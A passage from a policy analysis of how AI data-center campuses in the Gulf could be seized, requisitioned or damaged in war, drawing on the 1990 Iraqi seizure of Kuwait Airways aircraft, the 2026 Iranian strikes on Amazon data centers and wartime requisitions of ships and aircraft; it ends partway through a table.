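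Charles Allen was the CIA officer responsible for warning the government of coming crises. On July 25 he issued a "warning of war", which put the chance of some military operation at better than 60 percent. According to the political scientist Richard Russell, quoted in SourceWatch's *Charles E. Allen*, Allen stressed in the memo that Iraq would soon have enough troops in place to occupy much of Kuwait. On the morning of August 1, satellite photographs showed that Iraqi tanks and artillery had moved close to the border overnight. Allen then issued a "warning of attack", raised the odds to at least 70 percent and told the White House that Iraq would attack by the end of the day. Iraq invaded that evening, Washington time.

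### Why governments expected a bluff

Officials in Washington agreed that Iraqi troops were near Kuwait but disagreed about what Saddam wanted them for. A threat alone might have been enough to make Kuwait pay.

The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily for Wednesday, 25 July 1990* (1990) judged that Iraq was "probably" not bluffing. But its analysts expected any first move to be limited and meant to put more pressure on Kuwait, because they thought Saddam feared that a larger attack would bring in the United States. Allen thought the force was too big for a limited move, and told Dennis Mitzel, an Air Force officer, that it was far larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's share of the cross-border Rumaila oil field.

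Mitzel (1997), in *When Will We Listen?*, writes that leaders widely believed one Arab state would not attack another. As late as July 31, King Hussein of Jordan and President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt assured the Americans that Saddam was only blustering. President George H. W. Bush preferred their advice to that of his own intelligence officers, according to Just Security.

Kuwait's rulers also became less cautious. They had put their forces on full alert on July 17, but partly stood them down on July 26 because talks about oil production seemed to be going well. The next day, DIA officials told the Kuwaiti ambassador in Washington "unequivocally" that Iraq was going to invade, while the agency reported in its own digest that tensions were subsiding.

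The UAE was more worried than its neighbors. Mohamed bin Zayed, then one of its military leaders and now its president, asked the United States for refueling aircraft to help defend against an Iraqi air attack. Two arrived at Al Dhafra on July 24. Saudi Arabia's ambassador in Washington complained that the UAE should not have asked.

Mitzel overstates the case in arguing that anyone who read Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press should have regarded an invasion as nearly certain by July 17. Iraq had threatened Kuwait with force in 1961 and 1973 and backed down both times. In July 1990 it also made many of the same accusations against the UAE, which it never invaded. Allen's record was mixed as well, since he had warned earlier that year of a Soviet military crackdown in Lithuania that did not happen.

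However, a company didn't need to be certain of war to justify flying aircraft out of Kuwait for a fortnight. An even chance would have been enough, because a false alarm would have cost little. Dismantling a data center on the same odds would cost far more, and an operator that had done it twice unnecessarily would probably not do it again.

British Airways had less information than Allen did. Its flight from London landed in Kuwait for a scheduled stop early on August 2, after Iraqi troops had crossed the border, and Iraq took the passengers and crew hostage. In 2021 the British government admitted that its ambassador had reported the crossing before the plane landed and that officials had not told the airline.

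### The ten airliners

Ten Kuwait Airways aircraft, eight Airbuses and two Boeing 767s, were at Kuwait's airport when the Iraqis arrived. On August 6 Iraq's transport minister ordered the head of Iraqi Airways, the state airline, to fly them to Iraq for "safe keeping". Nine went to Basra within days. The tenth was under repair and left for Baghdad on August 20. These details come from *Kuwait Airways Corp v Iraqi Airways Corp* (2005), a High Court judgment in the long English lawsuit that followed.

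Iraq took the aircraft even though it meant to keep Kuwait, which it annexed that month. A captor that expected to stay might therefore still strip an AI campus and ship the chips home because it thought they would be safer or more useful there.

Iraqi Airways had pilots who could fly the planes out, but it needed more than pilots to run an Airbus fleet. Kuwait Airways engineers testified that three senior Iraqi Airways staff made a determined effort to recruit them in mid-August. They also described seeing a freighter at the airport being loaded with spare parts and ground equipment. On September 17, six weeks after the Iraqis gained physical control, a decree took effect that dissolved Kuwait Airways and gave everything it owned to Iraqi Airways. By then the Iraqis had begun painting some of the aircraft in their own airline's colors.

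Iraq kept the fleet for less than six months. It planned to use some of the Airbuses on flights between Baghdad, Basra and Kuwait. The coalition began its air war on January 17, 1991, and its bombs destroyed or irreparably damaged the four aircraft parked at Mosul. Iraqi crews flew the other six to Iran, where the last arrived on February 4.

### Looted equipment and captive staff

Iraqi forces also carried off computers, scientific instruments and medical equipment. They looted the Kuwait Institute for Scientific Research, the state's main applied research center, whose machines are the closest match to those at an AI campus. It is uncertain how many of those machines anyone in Iraq got working, and their fate is much less clear than that of the aircraft, which English judges examined for 16 years.

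Iraqi forces looted hospital equipment in Kuwait, but wartime accounts are a poor guide to how much they took. In October 1990 a Kuwaiti girl told members of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators. She turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington, and human rights investigators later found no reliable evidence for the story.

Iraq stopped many foreigners from leaving and held some Westerners at military and industrial sites as human shields. The hostages became part of the bargaining over the war. On December 2, Secretary of State James Baker said the United States would not attack if Iraq released all the hostages and left Kuwait, according to a chronology released by the US Department of Defense (1996). On December 6, about four months after the invasion, Saddam announced that the hostages could leave.

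Captive staff would make it harder for an operator to lock its machines. The operator could still revoke credentials and delete model weights from abroad, but the captor might punish the engineers at the site or force them to help undo the lockout. The captor would also want those engineers for their skills, as Iraqi Airways wanted the Airbus mechanics. The operator therefore has to get them out before locking the machines, which leaves less time for everything else when the warning is short.

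### The oil wells

Iraq's most valuable gain, Kuwait's oil fields, could not be moved. According to Al-Monitor, the CIA warned Bush that adding these fields to its own gave Iraq two of the region's three largest oil reserves. But on August 6 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on oil from both Iraq and occupied Kuwait, so Iraq had very little chance to sell the captured oil. The occupiers kept some facilities running for local use, including power stations.

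Retreating Iraqi forces blew up an estimated 750 oil wells, according to The National (2022). Firefighters put out the last fires in November 1991. The Iraqis also wrecked much of the electricity system. They destroyed what they could not take, which denied it to Kuwait and the coalition.

An AI campus's power plant, substations, cooling equipment and buildings are the equivalent of Kuwait's oil wells. A captor could use them only while it held the site, and would need outside suppliers to maintain them. If it had to leave, it might wreck them. Even if the operator had saved every chip, it would then get back a site that could take years to rebuild.

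### Why AI chips belong with the airliners

Like the aircraft, AI chips are worth a great deal for their weight and can be used elsewhere. Nvidia's GB300 systems hold 72 chips in a cabinet that weighs roughly one and a half metric tons. At about 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the first two buildings of Stargate UAE would hold some 70,000 chips in about 1,000 cabinets. The cabinets would weigh around 1,500 tons and fit on about 75 large trucks. The full gigawatt would need closer to 400 trucks. An army the size of Iraq's, which had thousands of vehicles on the road to Kuwait in July 1990, could supply that many.

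The work inside the data halls would take longer. The captor's crews would have to drain the liquid cooling and disconnect thousands of cables without damaging the connectors, and careless removal could ruin the machines. An occupier with seven months, as Iraq had in Kuwait, would have ample time, but a raiding force with two days would probably get away with only a small part of the hardware. Whether Iran could put either kind of force into the Gulf states is a separate question.

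The captor would then need somewhere to run the chips. Iraq already had airports, fuel and an airline, but it still sought Kuwaiti engineers. A country without a large liquid-cooled data center would need to build one or split the chips among smaller sites. Split up, the chips would be less useful for training a large model but good enough for running existing ones. The captor would also need software and replacement parts.

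Chips are easier to hide than airliners. Anyone could identify a Kuwait Airways Boeing by its serial number, and foreign airports would probably have impounded it, but a smuggler could break up a shipment of chips and sell them in small lots through several countries. Chips also lose value faster. An airliner can fly for 25 years, while a chip near the top of the range today may be unattractive to a leading AI company in five. A captor would therefore want to use or sell the chips quickly, and an owner who got them back after a long lawsuit would recover very little of their value.

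### The airline's lawsuit

Kuwait Airways sued Iraqi Airways in London in January 1991, during the war, and served the writ on the Iraqi airline's office there. Iraqi Airways argued that it was part of a sovereign state and that English courts could not judge what it had done on its government's orders.

In July 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted only part of this defense. As Tan (1995) summarizes the test in *Iraqi Airways cannot claim state immunity*, a state company gets immunity only if the act itself is governmental, and an order from the state is not enough. Flying the aircraft out of Kuwait met this test because it was part of the seizure, but keeping them after September 17 and treating them as the company's own fleet did not.

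If the same reasoning applied to a data center, the army that took the chips would be immune from suit, but a state-owned cloud company that later rented them out might not be. The owner could sue that company wherever it had an office or property, so a company that did no business abroad would face little risk.

An English judge also refused to recognize the Iraqi decree, so Iraqi Airways could not use it to prove that it owned the aircraft. In May 2002 the House of Lords rejected the Iraqi airline's appeal, according to a case summary of *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company (Conjoined Appeals 4 and 5)*. This left Iraqi Airways liable for the six aircraft that had gone to Iran.

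Kuwait had a weaker claim for the four aircraft bombed at Mosul. Another judge, Richard Aikens, had found that the Iraqi government directed every movement of the aircraft and would have parked these four at Mosul even if Iraqi Airways had never claimed them. They would have been destroyed anyway, so Iraqi Airways did not owe Kuwait for their loss. The House of Lords left this finding in place. Under similar rules, the owner of chips bombed in a captor's warehouse might struggle to recover their value from the company that had been using them.

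Dishonest evidence caused part of the delay. In 2003 a judge found that Iraqi Airways had used false testimony and forged documents to support its claim to immunity. The airline had begun absorbing the aircraft into its fleet before the decree, according to the summary of *Kuwait Airways Corp v Iraqi Airways Company*. Kuwait Airways then brought a further action, alleging that fraud had also produced the ruling on the four aircraft at Mosul. The judge did not describe the litigation as reaching its end until June 2007, in the High Court of Justice's *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company* (2007), and collecting the money took longer.

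### Thirty-one years of compensation

In 1991 the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Compensation Commission to pay people, companies and governments that could prove losses from the invasion, so most victims did not have to sue. The money came from a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

Claimants lodged about 2.7 million claims worth $352.5 billion, according to UN News' *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022). The UN Compensation Commission approved about 1.5 million of them and awarded $52.4 billion, or about 15 cents for each dollar claimed. Some claims were surely inflated, so this ratio doesn't show how much of their real losses victims typically recovered. The largest award was $14.7 billion to the state-owned Kuwait Petroleum Corporation for the oil-well fires, according to The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*.

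The United Nations Compensation Commission gave priority to individuals who had fled, suffered injuries or lost close relatives, according to The Media Line's *UN Votes To End Iraqi Payments to Victims of 1990 Kuwait Invasion*. Payments stopped between October 2014 and April 2018 while Iraq fought the Islamic State. The commission made the last payment, of $629 million to Kuwait, in January 2022. Its closing *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022) called the result an "unprecedented achievement".

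The UN compensation commission may be hard to repeat. Iraq had lost the war, it had oil to sell, and all five permanent members of the Security Council were willing to let the UN take part of the proceeds. If a foreign army seized a data-center campus, the operator could not count on any of these conditions. If the captor won the war, or a permanent member vetoed a similar commission on its behalf, the operator would have to rely on its insurance, and many commercial policies exclude war.

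## The Iran war of 2026 and Gulf data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the UAE, the first military strike on a public cloud (computers that a company rents out to customers of all kinds). Iran has fought its Gulf neighbors from the air and at sea rather than invading by land, as Iraq did in Kuwait in 1990, so this war is much better evidence about wrecking data centers than about seizing them.

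### Nine months of war

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| March 1 | Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, also suffers damage |
| April | Iran threatens several American technology companies and publishes its video about Stargate UAE |
| April 8 | The United States and Iran begin a ceasefire |
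| June 17 | The two presidents sign a memorandum meant to end the war |
| July 8 | The ceasefire collapses after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz |
| July 21 | Iran says it has destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain |
| September 15 | Amazon says it cannot restore its Bahrain region or part of its UAE region |

Accounts differ on whether the Bahrain site was hit directly on March 1. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, describes direct hits on the two Emirati sites but says that debris from a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports drone strikes on sites in both countries.

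RUSI thinks Iran very likely hit the Emirati sites on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf were fairly precise and a data center is a large target. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life there.

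The July attack is harder to confirm. The IRGC said it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain, but CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). The IRGC also claimed to have destroyed a radar and an F-15 in Jordan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*.

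Amazon's September disclosure makes the Bahrain claim more believable. Amazon could not restart several of its three sites in Bahrain, but it had permanently lost only one site in the UAE. Bahrain therefore had the worse damage, although RUSI had described only debris there. Arab News attributes the losses to the March drones, but if RUSI was right about March, later strikes probably did some of the damage.

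In early December, the war showed no sign of ending. After the June deal brokered by Qatar and Pakistan collapsed, the two sides kept trading strikes, though less often by the end of the year, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026). Qatari and Emirati officials met Vice President JD Vance on December 3 to try to revive the talks. Days earlier, President Trump had said that Washington no longer wanted an agreement, according to *Middle East conflict* by Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues (2026).

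### What Amazon and its customers lost

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power supplies. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should be safe if one fails. The March strikes damaged buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Payments, banking and consumer apps in the UAE went down. Amazon advised customers to move their work to regions outside the war zone.

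On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026) writes in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. The damage there spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon's multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A customer that followed the usual advice and spread its data across zones in Bahrain could therefore still have lost it.

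Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment and would give an update on restoring service "in the coming months", but it had not published a date. It should be able to afford the repairs, since it planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

Amazon's statement also indicates that the company still controlled what was left of the sites in September. It had finished assessing the damage, was still trying to recover data in the other zones, and was working with the authorities to restore service.

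A similar strike on Stargate UAE would probably destroy less data, because OpenAI presumably keeps copies of its models elsewhere, but the hardware losses would cost far more.

### The new plan for the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for the 5-gigawatt campus soon after the first attacks. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September, six people familiar with the matter described the likely changes. The first phase, the $30 billion Stargate UAE, will go ahead on its present site with some added protection. The authorities are likely to spread the later data centers over several sites and may build some of them underground. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains in the emirates of Ras al-Khaimah and Fujairah. The designs include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant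 concrete, and extra power and cooling.

Reuters could not determine how this would affect the campus's cost or schedule, or how close the authorities were to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) gives rough figures for building underground. Larry Hall, who sells bunker space in Kansas, puts the price of a hardened underground data center in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, twice that of a new one above ground. The shelter for an average-sized data center would cost about $200 million, before power, cooling and servers. Hall has a commercial interest in the subject, but even several such shelters would cost little compared with a $30 billion cluster. The delay could matter more than the cost, since Hall expects an underground site to take over three years to build, compared with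 one and a half to three years above ground.

Protecting data centers from drones would also make them easier for the host state to control. Emirati forces would presumably operate the interceptors and jammers, so soldiers would always be at or near each site. A data center inside a mountain has few entrances, and whoever guards them decides who goes in. Sites in Ras al-Khaimah and Fujairah would be under ruling families other than Abu Dhabi's, though Abu Dhabi has already sent armor to settle a succession in Ras al-Khaimah.

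Dispersal would make it harder for a captor to take everything at once, but the operator would have several sites to staff, supply and evacuate.

### If the foreign staff leave

In a war, the operator might fly its engineers home and leave local technicians to keep the power and cooling on. Little changes at first, because the operator can still run the machines over the network.

The owner starts to lose control of a campus when equipment breaks. The people on site decide which machines to repair, and if the network link fails, they may be the only ones who can restart anything. After some months they might install their own software to keep local services going, and they would then be running the campus themselves, perhaps with good intentions.

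In 2026 Amazon kept control of its accounts and moved its customers away. This is the natural response for a cloud company with regions worldwide, and it leaves less for anyone who seizes a data center. It works less well at Stargate UAE because the landlord, G42, has its own AI engineers. If OpenAI's and Oracle's staff left, G42 would be better prepared to take over than the Iranian airmen who kept Behshahr's equipment switched on in 1979.

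The operator can prevent much of this by deciding beforehand what happens when its last engineer leaves. It could shut the machines down and revoke local access, but then customers in the host state would lose service during a war. A government that depended on the campus would be unlikely to accept that.

### If the host state needs the machines

RUSI says most governments don't know in detail which of their critical services depend on which data centers, though they would find out quickly in an outage. A government might first ask the operator to restore hospitals and banks before other customers, then ask for a say in who gets computing time, and finally put its own officials in charge. Governments have used emergency powers in this way to take over foreign ships and aircraft. The data-center operator might agree to every step, and if it agreed freely there would be no seizure.

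The March outages gave the UAE a motive for such a step, but customers had the easier option of moving abroad. RUSI notes that Ukraine kept expanding its digital public services under Russian attack, and cites Estonia's "data embassy" as another example of how storing data abroad can help a state.

AI work may be harder to move abroad than ordinary cloud services. Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that computing capacity for running AI models is scarce. Larry Ellison of Oracle has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to give every Emirati government agency and commercial institution access to the most advanced models. If ministries came to rely on it and could not buy the same capacity elsewhere, the government would have a much stronger reason to claim priority use of it in an emergency.

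Taking priority could also make the campus a more legitimate target. Under the laws of war, an army may sometimes attack a site that serves both civilians and the military, if the expected military gain justifies the civilian harm. RUSI thinks this test would be hard to meet for a commercial cloud. The test would be easier to meet if the host had moved military work onto the campus.

### If Iran presses the host to expel the Americans

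Iran could also try to change who runs a campus without sending forces there. It would threaten American companies by name, hit one or two of their sites, and tell the host state that the attacks would stop once the Americans left. The host would cancel the leases, and a local company such as G42 would take over the buildings and perhaps the machines.

After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. In April the IRGC threatened Apple as well. According to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026), by late June the Gulf states had lost faith in the American security guarantee, and this gave Iran an advantage.

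So far the host countries have fought back, with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain all striking Iran. In early May the Emirati ambassador in Washington said the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. The continued construction of Stargate UAE in September is better evidence of that commitment, since an ambassador in Washington would say this in any case.

Expelling the companies would also hurt the host, which would lose its supply of chips and anger the country that helps defend it. The attacks might well continue, because Iran says it is targeting the American military bases, which would remain. If American forces left the Gulf, the host would lose their protection and might give up the data centers too. Iran's terms for a ceasefire in April included a full American withdrawal from the region's bases.

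A host under pressure would more likely stop short of expelling the American operator. It could let a lease expire or offer the next site to a company that Iran has no quarrel with. The operator would lose future business but keep its existing campus.

### Why an Iranian landing is unlikely

Iraq could invade Kuwait by land, but Iran would have to cross more than 200 kilometers of water to reach Abu Dhabi. Its navy has few large landing ships, and they would be easy targets for American and Emirati aircraft. In July the United States bombed Iran on ten nights in a row. Iran could not stop those raids, so it would struggle to protect a convoy for even one night, let alone supply an army across the Gulf for months.

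The captors would also have to get the chips home. The chips from the first two buildings of Stargate UAE would fill about 75 large trucks, and Iran would need a captured port and cargo ships to take them any farther. The captors would have to contend with the American troops at nearby Al Dhafra. A small raiding party might do some damage, but it could not run the campus or remove its chips.

Iran took three small islands near the Strait of Hormuz in 1971. Britain, which was about to withdraw from the Gulf, did not resist. An Iranian landing in Abu Dhabi would become less far-fetched if the Americans left in the same way, though it is a far bigger objective than an island.

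Some of Iran's allies could reach the Gulf states by land. Militias in Iraq are close to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and the Houthis, who hold much of Yemen, are near the Saudi border. Gulf forces have skirmished with the militias, and by December Saudi Arabia was again fighting the Houthis. These groups could raid across a border, but Amazon and Humain are developing their AI facility near Riyadh, hundreds of kilometers from either border, and neither group has an air force to cover an advance.

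### If a government falls

A war might also bring down the host government and leave its successors in control of the campus. The six Gulf ruling families were all still in power in early December, after nine months of attacks and lost oil exports. Iran's government was hit harder. On the first day, enemies who openly hoped to replace the regime killed its supreme leader, Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba took over and the state kept fighting.

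This suggests that bombing alone seldom topples a government, at least within months. The economic damage could take longer to have political effects, as it would in Iran, where Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was asked in December about possible new protests over living conditions. Bahrain's government has the weakest domestic support of the Gulf states. Amazon has also lost several of its three sites there, so a new government would inherit little working equipment.

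### How much warning the operators had

The war came with plenty of strategic warning. In January, the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003, while negotiators were still discussing Iran's nuclear program. That gave data-center operators several weeks to copy data abroad and stop new chip deliveries.

Tactical warning was much shorter. On February 27 the American ambassador to Israel told embassy staff that anyone who wanted to leave should do so that day. Trump ordered the attack that evening, about ten hours before the US military announced the first strikes. The drones reached Amazon's buildings before sunrise on March 1, less than a day after the announcement, which left no time to move equipment.

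It was also not obvious that data centers would be among the first targets. Tasnim published its list only after the attack. John Bekisz, a security consultant who advises data-center companies, told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

Later threats were specific but were little help in predicting when an attack would come. Iran singled out Stargate UAE in April, and builders were still working there in September. An operator that had abandoned the project in April would have lost at least five months of construction. In Bahrain, the collapse of the ceasefire on July 8 was a more useful warning than any threat, because it came 13 days before the attack that Iran claimed.

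Most ways of taking control of a data-center campus would give more warning than a drone strike. Iran would have to gather ships for a landing, and a host government that wanted priority would have to ask for it. The departure of foreign staff is the exception because it can begin within hours of the first strike.

### Whether the strikes failed

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Iran's strikes failed to make investors doubt that the Gulf was stable enough for AI. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), he argues that the reasons to build there have not changed. Sovereign wealth funds can wait decades for a return, energy is cheap, and the Gulf is close to large markets. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. Brookfield, a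 large investment firm, confirmed that its $20 billion data-center partnership with Qatar would go ahead.

The first of these arguments is the strongest. The last is weaker than it looks, because an AI model often takes several seconds to write an answer, and a user would hardly notice another tenth of a second.

Soliman also points to the Gulf's air defenses. By May 6 Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 got through, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 did. Soliman concludes that it is "eminently feasible" to defend AI data centers. But intercepting 95 percent of missiles and drones protects a country better than it protects one building. If each drone has a 4.9 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, then 14 drones sent at the same campus have an even chance of at least one hit, and 50 have a chance of more than 90 percent. The defenders could do better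 by placing interceptors around the campus, as the Emirati plan now proposes, and Iran could send more drones.

Governments have encouraged companies to store data inside the country for the sake of national control, but RUSI concludes from the strikes that Amazon's customers were safest if they could move their data out. It adds that relying on American companies may put a country at extra risk if an enemy is targeting those companies in particular. RUSI doesn't expect the Gulf to stop building data centers, since it still has the energy and the money.

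Events since May support both writers. Construction continued, as Soliman expected. But Soliman wrote before the ceasefire collapsed and before Amazon gave up on restoring its operations in Bahrain, and the Emiratis now seem to accept that a single giant campus is too exposed. Soliman, too, had recommended spreading capacity over several sites. Iran failed to stop the Gulf's AI program but has probably made it slower and more expensive.

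The American companies may be less patient than the governments. Soliman notes that their shareholders dislike long outages, and that in May most of the companies were saying little about their plans. If they stayed away while the sovereign funds kept building, the Gulf would have finished data halls and power lines with no American operator. G42 and Humain would be the obvious companies to run them.

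## Wartime requisition of foreign-owned and foreign-ordered ships and aircraft

Even without a coup or invasion, a host government could take over an AI campus if it needed computing during a war and could not get it elsewhere. Britain and the United States took foreign ships and aircraft for similar reasons in 1914, 1917, 1940 and 1941. Both were stable countries with independent courts, and they often acted before they entered the war. Norway waited more than five years for compensation, and the Ottoman Empire never received any.

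### Two Ottoman battleships, 1914

In the summer of 1914, British shipyards were finishing two battleships for the Ottoman navy, the *Sultan Osman* and the *Reşadiye*. The Ottomans had bought the *Sultan Osman* unfinished from Brazil for £2.75 million. Part of the money for the ships came from public collections in schools, cafés and markets, and large donors received a medal. By late July some 500 Ottoman sailors were waiting on a transport in the River Tyne to take the *Sultan Osman* home.

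On July 29, 1914, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, ordered British builders to hold the two ships they were building for the Ottomans. Britain seized both on July 31, four days before it entered the war. The attorney general had advised that no statute allowed this, but that the nation's safety might excuse it. In August Churchill offered the Ottomans £1,000 a day for each ship if they sent home the German crews they had since taken in. The Ottomans joined the war on Germany's side, and in the 1923 peace treaty Turkey gave up its claim to the money it had paid for the ships.

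The Ottoman Empire and Germany signed their secret alliance treaty on August 2, after talks that had begun before Churchill's order, so the seizure probably did not cause the alliance, although popular accounts often blame it. The seizure more plausibly affected later events. It angered the Ottoman public, and Germany won credit by transferring two of its own warships, the *Goeben* and the *Breslau*, as replacements. Those ships attacked Russian ports on October 29 and brought the empire into the war. If Britain had delivered the battleships, however, it might have had to fight them.

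### Norwegian ships in American yards, 1917

Norwegian buyers began ordering ships from American yards in July 1915 because submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than Europe could replace them. The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and on June 15 Congress authorized the president to requisition ships under construction and the contracts for them.

On August 3 the Emergency Fleet Corporation, a government-owned company, began telegraphing almost every American shipyard that it was requisitioning all the larger ships being built there. The order covered 437 steel ships. The yards kept working to the same plans, but now built the ships for the Corporation instead of the original buyers.

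Norway sent the explorer Fridtjof Nansen to negotiate. The Norwegians suggested that the United States use the ships during the war and for six months afterwards, while the buyers kept ownership. On October 6 the American government refused and said it was keeping title. The two countries eventually took 15 claims to arbitration at The Hague, before a tribunal made up of an American, a Norwegian and a Swiss president.

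In *Norwegian Shipowners' Claims* (1922), a Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal rejected the United States' argument that it had taken only hulls and materials. The tribunal held that the contracts were also property because they gave the buyers rights in the ships. Some contracts made the buyer a part owner with each installment. The Fleet Corporation had taken the buyers' place and kept the benefit of almost $2.5 million that the buyers had already paid the yards.

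This reasoning could help OpenAI at Stargate UAE, where G42 may own the chips. A company with only a contract to use the machines could argue that the host state took its property by taking the contract, though a later tribunal would not have to agree.

### How the tribunal set the price

The tribunal assessed the fair market value of each contract on October 6, 1917. It considered the contract price, the type of ship, the yard's reputation, the expected delivery date and how much of the material was on hand. It gave little weight to wartime speculation or to the low prices governments had imposed. It added a lump sum for five years' interest but refused Norway's request for compound interest.

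| Claim | State of the ship | American offer | Norway's final claim, without interest | Award, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Östlandet Steamship Company | Delivery expected in December 1917 | $1,184,700 | $2,478,960 | $2,890,000 |
| Harry Borthen | Keel never laid | $22,260 | $451,875 | $205,000 |
| All 15 claims | Various | $2,679,220 | $13,223,185 | $11,995,000 |

The Östlandet ship was nearly finished, and its owners received more than they had claimed before interest. Borthen received less than half.

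For an AI campus, the most useful part of this method is the valuation date. If a tribunal valued the chips as of the day of the seizure, the operator wouldn't bear the loss as they depreciated afterward. The operator probably wouldn't receive the full price that chips fetch in a shortage, though.

The American arbitrator thought his colleagues had exceeded their authority and refused to attend when they announced the award. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes found the award "confused, poorly reasoned," but his letter, published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to President Harding*, recommended payment. He thought that refusing to pay would damage American prestige and that a new tribunal might well uphold the award.

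Hughes also worried about a treaty clause dating from 1783 that protected Norwegian ships and goods from seizure for any public purpose. Norway had agreed not to raise it in the arbitration but could do so if the case reopened. The United States had relied on a similar clause when Spain took American property in Cuba. If a treaty or an operator's contract with a Gulf state included such a clause, the state might still seize the operator's property but would find it harder to refuse payment.

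The United States paid in February 1923. Papers Past's *Commandeered Ships* reports that, in an accompanying note, the United States denied that a government must treat neutral foreigners better than its own citizens when it requisitions ships.

### Sweden's aircraft and the idle ships, 1940 and 1941

Sweden was neutral in the Second World War and badly short of modern fighters. European factories were busy arming their own countries, so Sweden ordered 120 fighters from the American company Seversky, soon renamed Republic. It ordered another 144 from Vultee for $9 million, according to the Evening Post's *144 Planes for Sweden* (1940).

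Other governments soon noticed these orders. On May 16, 1940, the month before France surrendered to the advancing German forces, a French colonel brought the US Treasury an idea for getting aircraft within weeks. Young (1940), a Treasury official, recorded the visit in a memorandum and immediately afterward discussed Sweden's Vultee order.

The American government took Sweden's aircraft in two steps. First, *Proclamation No. 2413, Signed by President Roosevelt, July 2, 1940* (Roosevelt, 1940) required an export licence for arms from July 5. Officials refused many applications, which left foreign-owned goods in the United States. Some of the owners would not sell, and others had no legal authority to. Roosevelt (1940), in *Statement on Requisitioning Munitions and Equipment*, gave this as the reason for the second step, a law he signed on October 10 that let the government requisition the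 goods. Under the rules in the Federal Register (1940), an officer would take possession and issue a receipt, and officials would hold hearings on the fair price afterwards.

On October 24 the government requisitioned the last 60 Seversky fighters; the first 60 had already reached Sweden. The Army sent most of the requisitioned aircraft to the Philippines, where it lost them early in the war with Japan. It also turned 50 two-seat Seversky aircraft into trainers, according to avrosys.nu's *B 6*. None of the Vultee fighters reached Sweden. Aeroseum, a Swedish aviation museum, says in *The Swedish Air Force before World War 2* that the Americans already considered the Seversky design obsolescent. A government that is short enough of equipment will take second-rate machines, so an operator shouldn't assume that older chips are safe.

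Dozens of Danish merchant ships had been idle in American ports since Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940. On March 30, 1941, after Italian crews had sabotaged some of their own ships, the Coast Guard took custody of the Danish ships, along with Italian and German ones. An act of June 6 then let the president take over idle foreign merchant ships in American waters, with compensation. The Danish owners could do little about it because they lived under German occupation.

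### The right of angary

Under a rule called angary, a country at war may use or destroy neutral property on its own territory, or on territory it occupies, if it needs to and pays the owner. Rulers once used the rule to force foreign ships and their crews to carry troops. The modern rule covers the property but not the crew.

Lawyers have not agreed on whether the Norwegian case belongs under this rule. A law digest's headnote to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Norway and United States (Requisition of Shipbuilding Contracts Case)* (1922) classifies it as angary, but the tribunal said it was not a requisition of neutral property in the special sense of the laws of war. American officials had plenty of time to value the ships and pay for them, which an army in battle may not have.

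Angary would probably be of little use to a Gulf government today. The rule traditionally covers neutral property that is in the country temporarily, such as a ship in port. A data center is permanent, and an American company is hardly neutral while the United States is fighting Iran. The host would more likely use its own emergency laws, as the United States did in 1917, 1940 and 1941.

### How many days the owners had

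| Property | Warning sign | Taking | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman battleships | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia, July 28, 1914 | July 31, 1914 | 3 |
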